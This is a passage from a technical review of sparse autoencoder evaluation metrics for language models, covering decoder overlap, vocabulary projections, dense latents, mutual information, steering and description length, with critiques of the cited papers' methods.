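Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so c_dec was compared with sparse probing results on more than 100 tasks. The comparison used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, with three seeds per L0. On Llama, c_dec has a clear minimum. On Gemma, it drops steeply as L0 rises, then stays nearly flat over a wide range. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, near the elbow where the steep drop ends.

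On layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs, and probing performance again peaked near the elbow. Most of the public SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them, have an L0 below 100, which is too low if c_dec is right.

This is decent evidence that a high c_dec at low L0 is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that c_dec can find the best L0. The theory predicts that the best L0 is at the minimum of c_dec, but the probing results matched the elbow, which is at a different L0 on layer 5 of Gemma. Picking an elbow by eye also takes some judgement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec more for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong than for choosing one, and they note that it tracks probing less well at high L0. Sparse probing also doesn't show whether the latents at the elbow have more effect on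 the output.

Computing c_dec for one SAE is quick, but a single value isn't much use, because the evidence is in how the value changes with L0. A sweep over ten settings at 500 million tokens each means training on 5 billion tokens, before any repeats with other seeds. The score therefore takes little extra work for someone who has already run the sweep, but far more for someone who has only downloaded a single SAE.

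Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid the sweep by adjusting L0 during training to minimise c_dec. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. L0 also has to approach the right value from above. In the 50-feature setup, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

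### What chance alone produces

Cosines in high-dimensional spaces are hard to interpret without a baseline. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.021 and the average absolute cosine is about 0.017.

Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has a cosine a little above 0.08 with it. This is about four times the typical cosine for a single random pair, because the nearest direction is the closest of many draws. A closest-neighbour cosine of 0.08 is therefore not evidence of a relationship.

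*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) makes this mistake. It compares SAEs for what fine-tuning changed in a model with published SAEs for the original model, in 3,584 dimensions. The cosine between a latent and its closest match averaged about 0.071. The paper compares this with an expected value of about 0 and calls it weak but non-zero alignment. If the published dictionaries also have 16,384 latents, the right baseline is about 0.066, the expected cosine between a random direction and its closest match. The paper's medians run from 0.066 to 0.067, so the typical latent was no closer to the original dictionary than a random direction would be. Only 0.01% to 0.02% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.7.

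Ordinary dictionaries do contain decoder directions that are closer together than chance would predict. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single SAE on activations from all layers of Gemma 2 2B. The average closest-neighbour cosine was 0.249, with a standard deviation of 0.105, compared with about 0.09 by chance for a dictionary of that size. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public set, on layer 12 of the same model. Closest-neighbour cosines were again well above chance, but few were extremely high. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 near-duplicate latents, each with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97.

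Across all pairs, however, the cosines in the multi-layer SAEs were only slightly more spread out than those of random vectors. A latent can have a high cosine with a few others and still be nearly perpendicular to the rest, and c_dec averages over all pairs. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs. If every latent had one partner at a cosine of 0.71, like the mammal and pig latents in the absorption example, those pairs would add only about 0.00002 to c_dec.

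c_dec can detect mixing only if it is fairly strong and many latents share it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that if two columns both contain an amount γ of the same unrelated direction, their cosine rises by about γ², and they expect this increase to dominate the random overlap. In 2,304 dimensions, if every column contained 0.1 of the same direction, c_dec would rise only from 0.0166 to 0.0185. That increase might be visible in a careful sweep, but it is much smaller than the random overlap. Neighbour density averages a latent's cosines with only its nearest columns, so it keeps the local information and gives each latent its own score. Researchers have tried using it to predict steering.

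Low overlap between decoder directions does not guarantee a good SAE. The c_dec values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plot for layer 12 of Gemma lie roughly between 0.02 and 0.04. A dictionary of random directions, unconnected to the network, would score about 0.017, which is better than a good SAE. The score is therefore useful only for comparing SAEs of the same width trained on the same activations, where the reconstruction error keeps the columns tied to the data. Optimising c_dec directly would be a mistake, since pushing the columns toward randomness would improve it.

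### Overlap without mixing

A high cosine between two columns can also be harmless, because the columns may stand for related concepts. *Llama Scope* (2024) started from a latent that fires on major historical disasters and collected its nearest neighbours from three SAEs on the same layer, 36 latents in all. GPT-4o described every one as concerning wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. This is only one hand-picked cluster, and three SAEs trained on the same activations will often find the same concept three times. Still, the result is what we would expect if the network itself gives related concepts similar directions, in which case a faithful SAE would have to copy the overlap.

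Overlap can also come from a feature that isn't a single direction. If a concept varies continuously, as the orientation of a curve does in an image, its activations may lie on a curved surface, and an SAE may cover that surface with many latents whose columns point in slightly different directions. The study of feature manifolds found few candidates for this in Gemma Scope, but on the image model Inception-v1 a meaningful fraction of latents had a very close neighbour.

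*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) has a result that fits the mixing account better. It picked the best latent for each of 23 spelling categories, such as words that begin with "ab" or "ac". The median cosine between these latents' columns was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 64, and 0.008 in one with 131,072 latents and k = 128. The latents it examined in the larger SAE also seemed to have more specific meanings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would predict both differences from the higher L0, but the larger SAE also had four times as many latents, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

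A high cosine between two decoder columns doesn't guarantee that their latents fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two decoder columns and the similarity of their firing patterns can vary independently, even if reconstruction is exact. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) did find a strong relationship between the two when it compared latents across two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, that cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired. But many of those pairs are presumably the same latent found twice, and the relationship needn't hold for two latents in the same SAE, where a second copy would be redundant.

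The same paper distinguishes both from similarity of effect. The layers after the SAE can change the angle between two directions. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but if the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, adding either one has the same effect on the output. Decoder overlap therefore measures similarity in activation space, which may not match similarity of effect on the output.

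Matching-pursuit SAEs are the clearest case of decoder directions that overlap by design. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) replaces the one-step encoder with a loop that finds the decoder column with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. After each step the remainder is perpendicular to the column just used, so the next column can't account for the same part of the activation.

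With the earlier columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), copied encoder rows made the second latent fire wrongly on the activation (2, 0). Matching pursuit avoids this error with the same overlapping columns. It picks the first column and subtracts all of (2, 0), which leaves nothing for the second.

To measure overlap, Costa and colleagues used the Babel function. For a given r, it is the largest total of absolute cosines between any one column and r others. On vision models, the matching-pursuit dictionaries had higher Babel scores than standard ones, which means more overlap. Among the latents that fired on the same input, they had lower scores. They also reconstructed activations better at comparable sparsity. (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues later built on this design for models that handle both images and text, in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (2026).)

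The Babel function measures the worst case and c_dec measures an average, so these results don't prove that matching-pursuit SAEs would do badly on c_dec. The same paper includes a more direct test on synthetic features, which formed a tree of parent and child concepts with some overlap built in between siblings. At low to moderate overlap, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the structure both within and between levels, but the ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs didn't. The correct dictionary had overlapping columns, so one without overlap would have been wrong. Costa and colleagues don't claim that the design is better in general, and it also failed under strong overlap.

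### Reading a column through the vocabulary

The other approach compares a decoder column with the network's vocabulary. A language model ends by multiplying its last activation by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column per token. This gives each token a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Before this step, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so whatever an SAE latent adds at an early layer is still there at the end unless later layers cancel it.

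One can therefore skip the later layers and treat the decoder column as if it were the last activation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute

ℓ_i = FinalNorm(d_i) W_U

where FinalNorm is the rescaling the model applies before W_U. The result has one score per token, and sorting it gives the tokens that the latent should promote most. For one latent on layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the top ten include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest". No text goes through the model, and nobody has to collect examples of where the latent fires.

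They also do the same with the encoder row and the input embeddings, which shows the tokens that should make the latent fire. The two lists can differ a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, early latents tend to have a clear input list and a jumbled output list, and late latents tend to show the reverse.

To score a latent without reading its list, Liu and Deng started with 23 candidate measures and kept three:

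- Levenshtein similarity is the average spelling similarity of the top ten tokens, based on how many single-character edits turn one into another. "http" and "https" score high.
- Cosine similarity is the average cosine between the model's own embeddings of those ten tokens.
- Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens. It is low if a few tokens dominate.

A latent counts as "semantic" if it passes all three. The scores have no natural gap between good and bad, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and applied it to all the others. For the output side, this gave:

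| Model and calibration layer | Levenshtein, at least | Cosine, at least | Entropy, at most | Average pass rate over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 | 24.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 | 20.8% |

The pass rates mostly reflect the choice of threshold. With median cutoffs, half the latents on the calibration layer pass each criterion by construction. Moving the cutoffs to the 25th percentile raises the rate for Gemma 2 2B to 50.4%, and moving them to the 75th lowers it to 9.9%. The results therefore don't show that a quarter of Gemma's latents are meaningful. The pattern across layers is more reliable. On the output side, Gemma's pass rate is high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, while Llama's climbs from nearly zero to over 50%.

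The thresholds don't mean the same thing in each model either. An entropy of 0.55 corresponds to a score spread evenly over 1.7 tokens, and 2.911 to one spread evenly over about 18. On the input side, the cutoffs are between 4.598 and 4.605, and the maximum for 100 tokens is 4.605. A latent can therefore pass with its score spread almost perfectly evenly, so the criterion no longer picks out latents that favour a few tokens.

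### The judge and the ablations

Liu and Deng checked their classifier against Llama 3 70B Instruct. For each of the three models and both projections, they took 2,000 latents from each of eight layers, 1,000 that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three. They gave Llama each latent's top five tokens and asked for a yes or no on whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the classifier's in about 90% to 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.83.

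That agreement is good but inflated, because the sample excludes every latent that passed only one or two criteria. A judge and a classifier would be most likely to disagree on these borderline cases.

More importantly, the judge was given only the token list, and the classifier's scores are computed from the same list. Their agreement shows that three simple formulas can identify a coherent set of words, but not that the latent fires when those words are relevant, or that the model becomes more likely to produce them when it does. A dead latent whose column happened to point toward "ice" and "freezer" would pass both tests.

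Liu and Deng ran a separate causal test. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they sampled 100 passing latents from each of eight layers, ablated each one on the text that made it fire most strongly, and measured how far the logit of the latent's top token moved. For comparison, they did the same with a matched latent that failed all three criteria, fired at the same position, and had a decoder column of nearly the same length. Depending on the layer, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing latents and about 0.1 or less for failing ones. The passing latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

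Even on layer 5 of Gemma, removing a latent moved its predicted token by a median of 1.36, so the later layers hadn't cancelled the effect. This is evidence that the projection predicts something about the output.

The comparison with failing latents is much less fair. The token came from the passing latent's own list, so there was no reason to expect the failing latent to affect it. The text was also the passing latent's best example, so the failing latent was probably firing more weakly, which would make its ablation smaller. The latents were matched only on the length of their decoder columns. Passing latents also changed the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary far more. That measure doesn't depend on the choice of token, but the difference in firing strength still affects it. A better control would ablate each failing latent on its own best text and measure the effect on its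 own top token.

Failing the vocabulary criteria isn't proof that a latent is bad. Liu and Deng also projected decoder columns onto the weights that determine which earlier tokens the next layer's attention heads draw on. By their criteria, 54% of the latents in Gemma 2 9B could sharply focus at least one head. In 98% to 100% of pairs, ablating one of these latents shifted that head's attention more than ablating a comparison latent did, although this comparison has the same problem with firing strength. In most of Gemma's layers, latents that failed the vocabulary criteria tended to have stronger links to attention. A latent whose top tokens look random may therefore be helping the model move information between tokens, which a list of words can't show.

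## The case for activation statistics and mutual information

Scores computed only from encoder rows and decoder columns don't measure how an SAE uses its latents. Suppose a latent's row and column are the same unit vector, so its alignment score is 1. If its encoder bias is −100 and no activation has an inner product above 50 with the row, the latent never fires. With a bias of zero, it might fire on half of all tokens. Its alignment score, its overlap with other columns and the words it should promote are the same in both cases. Reading the bias as well wouldn't be enough to determine the firing rate, which also depends on the activations. The same latent may never fire on English prose but fire constantly on computer code.

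Activation statistics, computed from a log of when the latents fire on sample text, fill this gap.

### Counting firings

A latent's firing frequency, p_i, is the share of inputs on which z_i is above zero. The frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 has an average frequency of 0.4%.

A latent is counted as dead if it never fires on the evaluation data, though it may fire on other data. A latent with frequency p has a probability of about e^(−pN) of not firing on any of N independent tokens. If it fires once in 10 million tokens on average, it has a 37% chance of appearing dead in a sample of 10 million. Real firings cluster in particular documents, which makes a miss even more likely.

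A live latent can also be useless if it repeats another one. *Beyond SAEs* calls latents duplicated when their decoder columns point in nearly the same direction, and reports the fraction of a dictionary that is neither dead nor duplicated. Duplicates can raise the similarity measured between seeds. On Pythia 160M, one incomplete version of the paper's training method produced 3,191 duplicates among 12,288 latents. Its dictionaries still matched slightly better across seeds than those of the full method, which had no duplicates (average cosines of 0.84 and 0.81). This advantage came partly from the duplicates, since the score fell once they were gone. MCS therefore needs an accompanying count of duplicates.

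Other statistics describe how evenly a dictionary spreads its work. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all latents have the same total activation and close to 1 if a few have nearly all of it. They compared TopK with their own design, which adjusts each latent's sparsity penalty to its recent activity and adds a penalty on squared firing strengths. On Pythia 70M, at an L0 of about 128, the results were:

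| | TopK | Chaudhry and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| Activation in the top 10% of latents | 86.1% | 48.2% |
| Variance explained | 0.904 | 0.854 |

It is unclear whether the second column describes a better dictionary. Some concepts are far more common than others, so a correct dictionary would be uneven too. If concept frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, and all latents fired at the same strength, a perfect dictionary of this size and L0 would have a little over 60% of its activation in the top 10%, which is between the two results. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained TopK without the extra loss term that usually keeps its latents alive, so its death rate looks worse than it would in practice, and they left interpretability to later work.

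### Are very frequent latents a fault?

Many SAEs have some latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers call these latents dense and have tended to regard them as a defect, because a sparse method is supposed to produce latents that fire rarely, and the passages on which a dense latent fires often have nothing obvious in common. Dense latents also use up much of the sparsity budget, since ten latents that each fire on 40% of tokens add 4 to L0. A natural suspicion was that training had produced a few general-purpose directions that reduce reconstruction error without representing anything.

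Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this by retraining. They took an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense latents reappeared. The pattern was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

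So the cause lies in the activations rather than an accident of one training run. The control could be stronger, because directions that are always active probably account for more of the activations' variance than the same number of rare ones, so removing them changes the data more. The experiment also doesn't show that the network uses these directions.

The dense latents had an unusual geometry. They tended to come in antipodal pairs, whose encoder rows point in nearly opposite directions and whose decoder columns do too. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score:

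s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(w_i, w_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Most dense latents scored more than 0.9, particularly those with a frequency above 30%. The relation between frequency and antipodality held in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

Such pairs make sense if the network stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's activation can't go below zero, so the SAE needs one latent for each sign, and if the quantity is rarely zero, one of the two is nearly always firing. The score uses only weights, so it could flag likely dense latents without recording any activations. However, two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, because two positive cosines have a positive product. Sun and colleagues didn't see such duplicates in their SAEs, but other SAEs have them, so it is worth checking the signs of the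 cosines.

They then worked out what many of the dense latents track. Some follow the token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. This information is relevant to almost every prediction, so it would be useful for a network to have it available all the time. Others promote words that begin with a particular letter. One latent on layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

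The strongest evidence comes from latents that would look worthless if judged by the tokens they promote, which are mostly junk. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Only 0.4% of the latents on layer 25 had a substantial part of their encoder row in the ten weakest directions, but three quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. When Sun and colleagues removed one antipodal pair's direction from the activations, the network's predictions became more confident. The likely explanation is the rescaling before the unembedding, which divides the activation by its overall size. Adding length in a direction that barely affects the logits therefore shrinks everything else and flattens the prediction. When they held the rescaling factor fixed, most of the effect disappeared.

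Another group of latents, in the middle layers, seems to track whichever topic is current. One pair alternated between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Steering toward one latent in such a pair often moved the network's continuation toward the topic it had tracked earlier in the same text. For the 11 best pairs, a judge model called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when it saw examples from other texts. A single fixed explanation would describe such a latent badly, so the latent would score poorly on autointerpretability even though steering with it works.

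High frequency is therefore not enough reason to discard a latent. But the causal tests cover only a few of the dense latents, and ablating some of those in the weak directions had a negligible effect on confidence, so the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title.

### The size of the code

A different statistic compares the length of an activation with the length of its code, the list of firing strengths z. If every decoder column has length one and the reconstruction is exact, then, leaving out the decoder bias,

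‖x‖² = Σ_i z_i² + Σ_{i≠j} z_i z_j cos(d_i, d_j)

If the columns are perpendicular, the second sum is zero and the code is exactly as long as the activation, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, extend this to columns that are nearly perpendicular. With ε as the largest absolute cosine between any two columns, they prove that

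‖x‖² / (1 + ε(m − 1)) ≤ ‖z‖² ≤ ‖x‖² / (1 − ε(m − 1))

The upper limit is meaningful only if ε(m − 1) is below 1. Columns that satisfy this condition must be linearly independent, and at most n columns can be linearly independent when the activation has n entries. The upper limit therefore never applies to a dictionary with more latents than activation entries, which is the case the theorem is meant for.

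The lengths can still be close in practice. Only latents that fire contribute to the sums, and if the cosines between their columns are small and random in sign, like those between random directions, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the two squared lengths would then typically differ by about 5%. A larger gap suggests that the active columns overlap systematically, that the SAE underestimates the strengths, or that it reconstructs badly.

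Lee and colleagues turn the gap into a score for each input:

ε_LBO(x) = |‖x‖² − ‖z‖²| / ((m − 1)‖z‖²)

They interpret it as the least overlap a dictionary would need to produce this activation from a code of this length. The score can reveal faults that reconstruction error misses. In the earlier example, two latents with columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both fire at strength 5 and reconstruct (6, 0) perfectly. The squared length is 36 for the activation and 50 for the code, so the score is 14/50, or 0.28. A single latent with column (1, 0) would score 0.

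But whenever a single latent reconstructs an activation exactly, the two lengths are equal by definition. The giant lookup table therefore gets a perfect score, and so does absorption in the mammal and pig example, where only one latent fires at a time. Dividing by m − 1 also makes wide dictionaries look better than narrow ones, so only SAEs of the same width can be compared by this score.

Lee and colleagues computed the score for public SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, using 1,000 text sequences. The score followed roughly the same trend across layers as reconstruction error, but the two disagreed about which layers were best and worst, and their values were distributed differently across inputs. They conclude, correctly, that the score captures something that reconstruction error doesn't. But they didn't check the score against interpretability or an intervention, so the comparison doesn't show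 that this additional information is useful.

They also argue that pretrained dictionaries are unreliable because the largest cosine similarity between any two vectors in a dictionary exceeds a limit that random constructions can meet, about 0.5 for a typical GPT-2 SAE. This test is harsh because one pair of near-duplicates is enough to fail it, and overlap between related concepts can be harmless.

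### Mutual information needs a second variable

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a latent that is either on or off and fires with frequency p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The mutual information between the latent Z and some other variable X is the average reduction in this uncertainty from learning X:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

If X is the SAE's input and Z is whether a latent fires, their mutual information equals the entropy of Z. A latent is a fixed function of its input, so knowing the input leaves no uncertainty about whether the latent fires, and H(Z | X) is zero. The entropy is 0.08 bits at a firing frequency of 1%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 1 bit at 50%, so preferring latents that carry more information about the input means preferring those that fire closer to half the time.

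Used this way, mutual information only measures firing frequency in another form, and it favours dense latents. A latent that fired on an arbitrary half of the vocabulary would get the highest possible score.

To say anything about meaning, the score needs a second variable other than the whole input, such as a label, the current token, the dataset a text came from, another latent or the network's output. Suppose a latent fires on 20% of the texts in set A and 2% of those in set B, and a text is equally likely to come from either. Overall it fires on 11% of texts. Its information about the set is

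I = H(0.11) − ½H(0.20) − ½H(0.02) = 0.500 − 0.361 − 0.071 = 0.068 bits

Most of the mutual information comes from texts on which the latent fires. It fires on only 11% of texts, but each of these has a 91% chance of being from A, which removes 0.56 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. When the latent doesn't fire, the chance of A falls from 50% to 45%, which removes less than 0.01 bits.

| Fires in A | Fires in B | Latent's own entropy | Information about the set | Share of firings in A |
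|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.50 bits | 0.068 bits | 91% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.00 bits | 0.029 bits | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.05 bits | 0.005 bits | 100% |

With the second variable, a latent no longer scores higher just for being dense, as the third row shows. But mutual information still gives rare latents low scores. The latent in the last row identifies set A with certainty whenever it fires, yet it scores less than a tenth as much as the latent in the first row because it rarely fires. Such a low score is reasonable if the aim is to classify texts with one latent, but not if the aim is to find latents with a clear meaning.

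The last column of the table is a simple version of class purity, which has the opposite weakness. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) used purity to judge SAEs trained on image models. A latent's purity is the fraction of its firings that belong to the ImageNet class on which it fires most often. With the image model CLIP, the average purity was 0.22 when 32 latents could fire per image and 0.10 when 128 could. A latent that fires on a single image has a purity of 1, even if it carries little information about the class, and a latent for fur has a low purity because many kinds of animal have fur.

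High mutual information between two latents usually indicates redundancy. Two latents that always fire together, on 1% of inputs, share 0.08 bits, which is all the entropy in whether either one fires. But an antipodal pair shares one bit if each latent fires on exactly the half of inputs where the other doesn't, even though neither could replace the other.

The effective rank of co-activation extends the idea from pairs to groups. One common way to compute it is to take the matrix of correlations between the latents' firing strengths, divide its eigenvalues by their sum, calculate the entropy of the resulting shares in bits, and raise 2 to that power. For two latents with a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. Their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and the effective rank is 1.4. It would be 2 if they were uncorrelated and 1 if they always rose and fell together.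 A low value can mean that a group contains duplicates, or only that its concepts tend to occur in the same texts. (Researchers have also tried co-activation as a predictor of steering.)

Mutual information between a latent and the network's output is still only a correlation, even though it seems like the most relevant choice. A latent that fires on "New" will carry information about whether the network predicts "York", even if the network doesn't use the latent's direction to make that prediction.

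### Bins and small samples

Treating a latent as on or off discards how strongly it fires. To include the strengths, one has to sort them into bins, and the entropy becomes

H(Z) = H(p) + p · H(strength when firing)

If a latent's activation strength is divided into 128 equally likely levels, specifying the strength when the latent fires takes 7 bits. A latent that fires 1% of the time then has an entropy of 0.15 bits, 0.08 for whether it fires and 0.07 for how strongly, and one that fires half the time has 4.5 bits. Doubling the number of levels adds p bits, where p is the fraction of the time the latent fires. A latent's information about the input therefore depends on the arbitrary number of levels as well as on how often it fires. *Interpretability as Compression*, an online post, proposes a less arbitrary way to choose that number, by reducing it until the reconstruction error or the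 network's prediction loss exceeds a tolerance set in advance.

Information about a label is better behaved, because it can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is 1 bit for two equally likely sets. But finer bins cause another problem. In a finite sample, a latent that has nothing to do with the label will fire slightly more often in one set by chance, and the formula counts this as information. The error is always upward for an unrelated latent. For r levels, c labels and N independent texts, it averages about

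(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 200 texts and two sets, the formula gives 0.004 bits for an on/off latent and 0.054 bits for one with 16 levels, which is nearly as much information as the latent in the worked example actually carries. The formula is rough when some bins contain only a few texts, as often happens with rare latents. N should count documents, not tokens, because tokens from the same document aren't independent.

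Searching a whole dictionary makes this worse. Among 65,536 unrelated on/off latents that fire fairly often, the highest score would be about 0.07 bits on 200 texts and below 0.001 bits on 20,000. One remedy is to shuffle the labels and recompute the scores to see how high they go by chance. Another is to choose the latents on one half of the texts and score them on the other.

### From information to steering

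*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) applies mutual information to steering. It starts from the quantity calculated in the worked example, the information a latent carries about which of two datasets an input came from. When the datasets are equally likely, this equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The paper sums it over all latents to get a distance between the network's present pattern of firings and a target pattern, and aims to find a steering vector that reduces this distance.

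The calculation needs an estimate of how steering changes the firing frequencies. Adding a little of latent j's decoder column to an activation changes the input to latent i by w_i · d_j, the inner product of i's encoder row and j's column. To a first approximation, the resulting change in the distance is proportional to

t_j = Σ_i (w_i · d_j) p_i(1 − p_i) η_i

where p_i is latent i's current frequency and η_i is the rate at which the distance changes as that frequency rises. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) comes from approximating each latent's on/off response with a smooth S-shaped curve, on which a push has the most effect near 50%.

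The term with i = j contains latent j's alignment score, and the others contain its interference with the rest of the dictionary. So t_j combines encoder-decoder matching with the slope of mutual information. But a latent that carries more information doesn't always get more weight. When steering from set B toward set A, the latent that fires on 20% of texts in A and 2% in B has p(1 − p)η = −0.025, and the one that fires on 60% and 40% has −0.070. The second gets nearly three times the weight, although it carries less than half as much information about the set.

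Morise tested the method by steering a model to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives, when the prompt didn't specify the kind. Each kind had at least 10,000 example texts, and a judge model classified the output for 200 test topics. The full method adds latents one at a time, accounting for second-order effects and rejecting any latent that would move the model too far from general text. The main baseline, SDCV, selects latents by the difference between their average activations on the two datasets, relative to how much those activations vary.

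On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best scores exceeded 90% for four of the seven kinds, and the method beat the baseline on six. For Gemma 2 9B, with 100 latents per steering vector, the results average out as follows over the seven kinds:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Morise's method | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| SDCV | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| Asking in the prompt, no steering | 82.0% | 82.0% |

The difference at layer 20 is negligible. At layer 31 it is larger, but about three quarters of it comes from questions about scope alone, where the scores were 92.5% and 59.5%. These are also the best results over a range of steering strengths, and Morise's method was tried with two settings of an extra parameter, so it had more chances to do well by luck.

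Another test used prompts designed to get harmful answers out of Llama. A simpler version that uses only first-order effects got the highest overall safety score of the steering methods. Of the ten most influential latents, four fired on text related to safety or refusal. The other six fired on conversational phrases such as "Thank you for sharing", so a search for latents with an obvious safety meaning would have missed them.

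Morise also steered at layer 16 for one token and recorded the firing patterns at four later layers. The distance to the target changed smoothly with steering strength at all four, and the strength that minimized it was similar across layers. This supports using the distance to monitor an intervention.

Neither these experiments nor the other papers considered here test t_j by ablating or steering with individual latents. A steering vector made of 100 latents can work well even if t_j is a poor guide to any one of them. Morise also doesn't report how well the method works without the encoder-decoder products, so we can't tell how much they contribute. No other quantity in these papers combines mutual information with encoder-decoder matching.

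### Description length

Entropy can also count against a latent. *Interpretability as Compression* treats an SAE as a way to send activations to someone who already has the decoder, and measures how many bits the message takes. If each latent is coded separately, the average length is the sum of the latents' entropies, so the same entropy that makes a dense latent look informative also lengthens the message. The post uses separate codes because people interpret latents one at a time, and a code that exploited all their interactions would be shorter but unreadable.

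A simpler estimate is L0 × (B + log₂ m), where B is the number of bits for each firing strength and log₂ m is the number needed to identify which of the m latents fired. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly at 8 bits each would take 6,144 bits.

The log₂ m term penalises the giant lookup table for its dictionary size. The post gives 13,993 bits for a table covering every possible sequence of 128 GPT-2 tokens. This appears to be a mistake, because the post multiplies the two terms where the formula adds them. Their sum is about 2,006 bits. The SAE still needs fewer bits, but the gap is much smaller, and the comparison favours the SAE because it is allowed some error while the lookup table is exact.

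To compare real SAEs, one sets a fixed error level, trains several SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it, and chooses the one with the shortest description. The post did this on images of handwritten digits. Very wide, sparse dictionaries learned something close to whole digits, and narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description fell in between, and its latents looked like line segments that many digits share. This result is encouraging, but it depends on looking at the latents for a simple dataset. The post didn't test whether the same criterion picks the better SAE for a language model.

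Description length and L0 sometimes rank dictionaries differently. Suppose two unrelated concepts each occur in 10% of inputs. Two latents represent them with an L0 of 0.20 and, ignoring activation strengths, a description length of 0.938 bits. Adding a third latent for inputs with both concepts, and turning the other two off on those inputs, lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. Description length therefore penalizes a needless combined latent that L0 favors. If the concepts nearly always occur together, the combined latent shortens the description and is arguably worth having.

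Absorption is harder to rule out. Suppose mammals appear in 10% of inputs and pigs in 1%. If a mammal latent fires on every mammal and a separate latent fires on pigs, the description takes 0.550 bits. If the mammal latent stays silent on pigs, it takes 0.517 bits, so the faulty dictionary scores better. For hierarchies like this, the post suggests sending the pig latent's state only when the mammal latent is on. This reduces the correct dictionary's description to 0.516 bits, just below the faulty one's, but it requires knowing which latents belong under which.

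## The case that only an intervention shows what a latent does

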